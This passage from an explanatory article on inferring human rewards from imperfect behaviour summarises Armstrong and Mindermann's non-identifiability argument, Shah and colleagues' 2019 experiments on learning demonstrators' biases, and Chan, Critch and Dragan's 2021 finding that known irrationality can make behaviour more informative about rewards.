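Even then, the problem of the negated reward would remain. The negated reward's program might be a few bits longer than the original's, and under a prior that halves with each extra bit, a ten-bit difference favours the shorter program by about 1,000 to 1. But which program is shorter can depend on the programming language. In a language designed for minimisation problems, the negated version might be shorter, and the simplicity prior would then favour it for reasons unrelated to the person.

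Two opposite rewards can also explain the same behavior when the planner is competent. In Armstrong and Mindermann's poker example, Alice holds a full house and calls instead of folding. She may want to win money and judge from the cards that Bob's hand is probably worse, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and judge from his confident play that his hand is better. Calling makes sense in both cases, given her beliefs. Observing her when she knows Bob's cards would separate the explanations, but only if the observer assumes that her aims and competence are the same in both situations.

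### What can replace an assumed error model

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need "normative assumptions", beliefs about likely rewards and reasonable behaviour that observation alone can't supply. People often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so they must already share such assumptions.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether a few weak assumptions are enough to learn a demonstrator's biases from data. They assume that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks, and combine this with one of two further assumptions:

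- The observer knows the person's reward in some of the tasks. This rules out a planner that minimises rewards, as well as one that ignores them.
- The person is close to optimal. This rules out a planner that minimises rewards without requiring the observer to know any of them.

Tasks with known rewards, such as the driver's paid quiz, are useful only if the person has the same biases elsewhere. The other option, assuming that the person is near-optimal, can be wrong for exactly the decisions in which people most need help.

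Both versions represent the planner with a neural network. The version with known rewards first trains the network to predict the demonstrator's policies from those rewards. It then keeps the network fixed and adjusts the unknown rewards until the network's predictions match the remaining policies. The version that assumes a near-optimal demonstrator first trains the network on simulated optimal agents, then adjusts the network and the rewards together.

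The researchers simulated 12 demonstrators on 14 × 14 grids. Six always took an action they rated best: an optimal planner, a naïve and a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, a short-sighted planner, a planner that overestimated the chance that its moves would succeed, and one that underestimated it. The other six were the same planners with softmax noise. Each method received 8,000 demonstrated policies, and in the version with known rewards, 7,000 of them came with the reward. The table shows the share of the maximum reward that a planner obtained using the inferred rewards, averaged over each group of six.

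| Method | Demonstrators without noise | Demonstrators with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes optimal behaviour | 87% | 47% |
| Network, assumes Boltzmann behaviour | 75% | 85% |
| Network, learns the planner from known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Network, starts near optimal and learns the planner | 87% | 86% |
| Network, learns the planner without that start | 3% | 3% |
| Exact soft value iteration | 96% | 48% |

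Learning the planner gives good results for both groups, while each fixed assumption fails badly for one of them. Most of this advantage seems to come from adapting to the amount of noise rather than discovering systematic biases, because without noise the learned planners do no better on average than the network that assumes optimal behaviour. The clearest evidence that the method learned a bias comes from the noisy hyperbolic discounters. For them, learning the planner with known rewards raised the result to about 99%, compared with about 76% under the Boltzmann assumption, but starting the planner near optimal brought no such improvement.

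The last row shows that using a network reduces the reward obtained. For the optimal demonstrator, exact planning obtained 98% of the maximum reward, while the two successful learning methods obtained 87% and 89%. Exact planning also did better for every biased demonstrator without noise, although it did not model their biases. Shah and colleagues conclude that errors in the network's planning currently outweigh the benefit of learning biases. This may change with better networks, since the experiments used a 2019 design on small problems.

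The version without a near-optimal start illustrates what Armstrong and Mindermann prove. On new grids with the same rewards but different walls, it predicted 72% of the optimal demonstrator's actions, compared with 64% for the version that started near optimal. But the rewards it inferred were nearly useless for planning, so judging the two versions by their predictions would have meant choosing the wrong one.

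### When known irrationality helps

If the observer knows how a person errs, the errors can reveal more about the reward than perfect behaviour would. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) prove in *Human irrationality* that in some problems, flawless behaviour contains no information about which of the possible rewards is correct, while a known Boltzmann policy determines it completely. This is because, as with the driver's two roads, the frequency of mistakes reveals the size of a preference.

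Systematic errors can also help identify the reward. Chan and colleagues simulated drivers merging into traffic, with four equally likely rewards that differed in how much the driver valued speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars under all four rewards, so observing them provided almost no information about the reward. Drivers who planned three or five steps ahead left the road to overtake if they valued speed enough. Observing a driver who planned three steps ahead provided about half the information needed to identify the reward.

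The researchers also tested eight kinds of bias in 20 random decision problems, each with 64 possible rewards. With enough data, every bias except one based on loss aversion had at least one setting that made behaviour more informative than perfectly rational behaviour. But these were the best settings for each bias, and many others made inference worse. Real people's biases may not be of a helpful kind or strength.

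The advantage also depends on modelling the bias correctly. When Chan and colleagues assumed Boltzmann behaviour with β = 10 for demonstrators with other biases, the inferences could be worse than the prior, so ignoring the demonstrations would have been better. For example, a short-sighted walker takes a small reward nearby because a larger one is beyond its planning horizon. A Boltzmann observer concludes that the distant reward can't be much larger.

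Observers often did better with an imperfect model of the demonstrator's bias than with the Boltzmann assumption. In many cases, knowing the type of bias but not its strength was enough. For short-sighted demonstrators, even assuming the wrong kind of short-sightedness worked better, such as steep discounting when the person actually ignored everything beyond a fixed horizon. But the Boltzmann observer used a fixed β, so some of its errors may have come from overestimating the demonstrators' skill. Fitting β could have reduced those errors.
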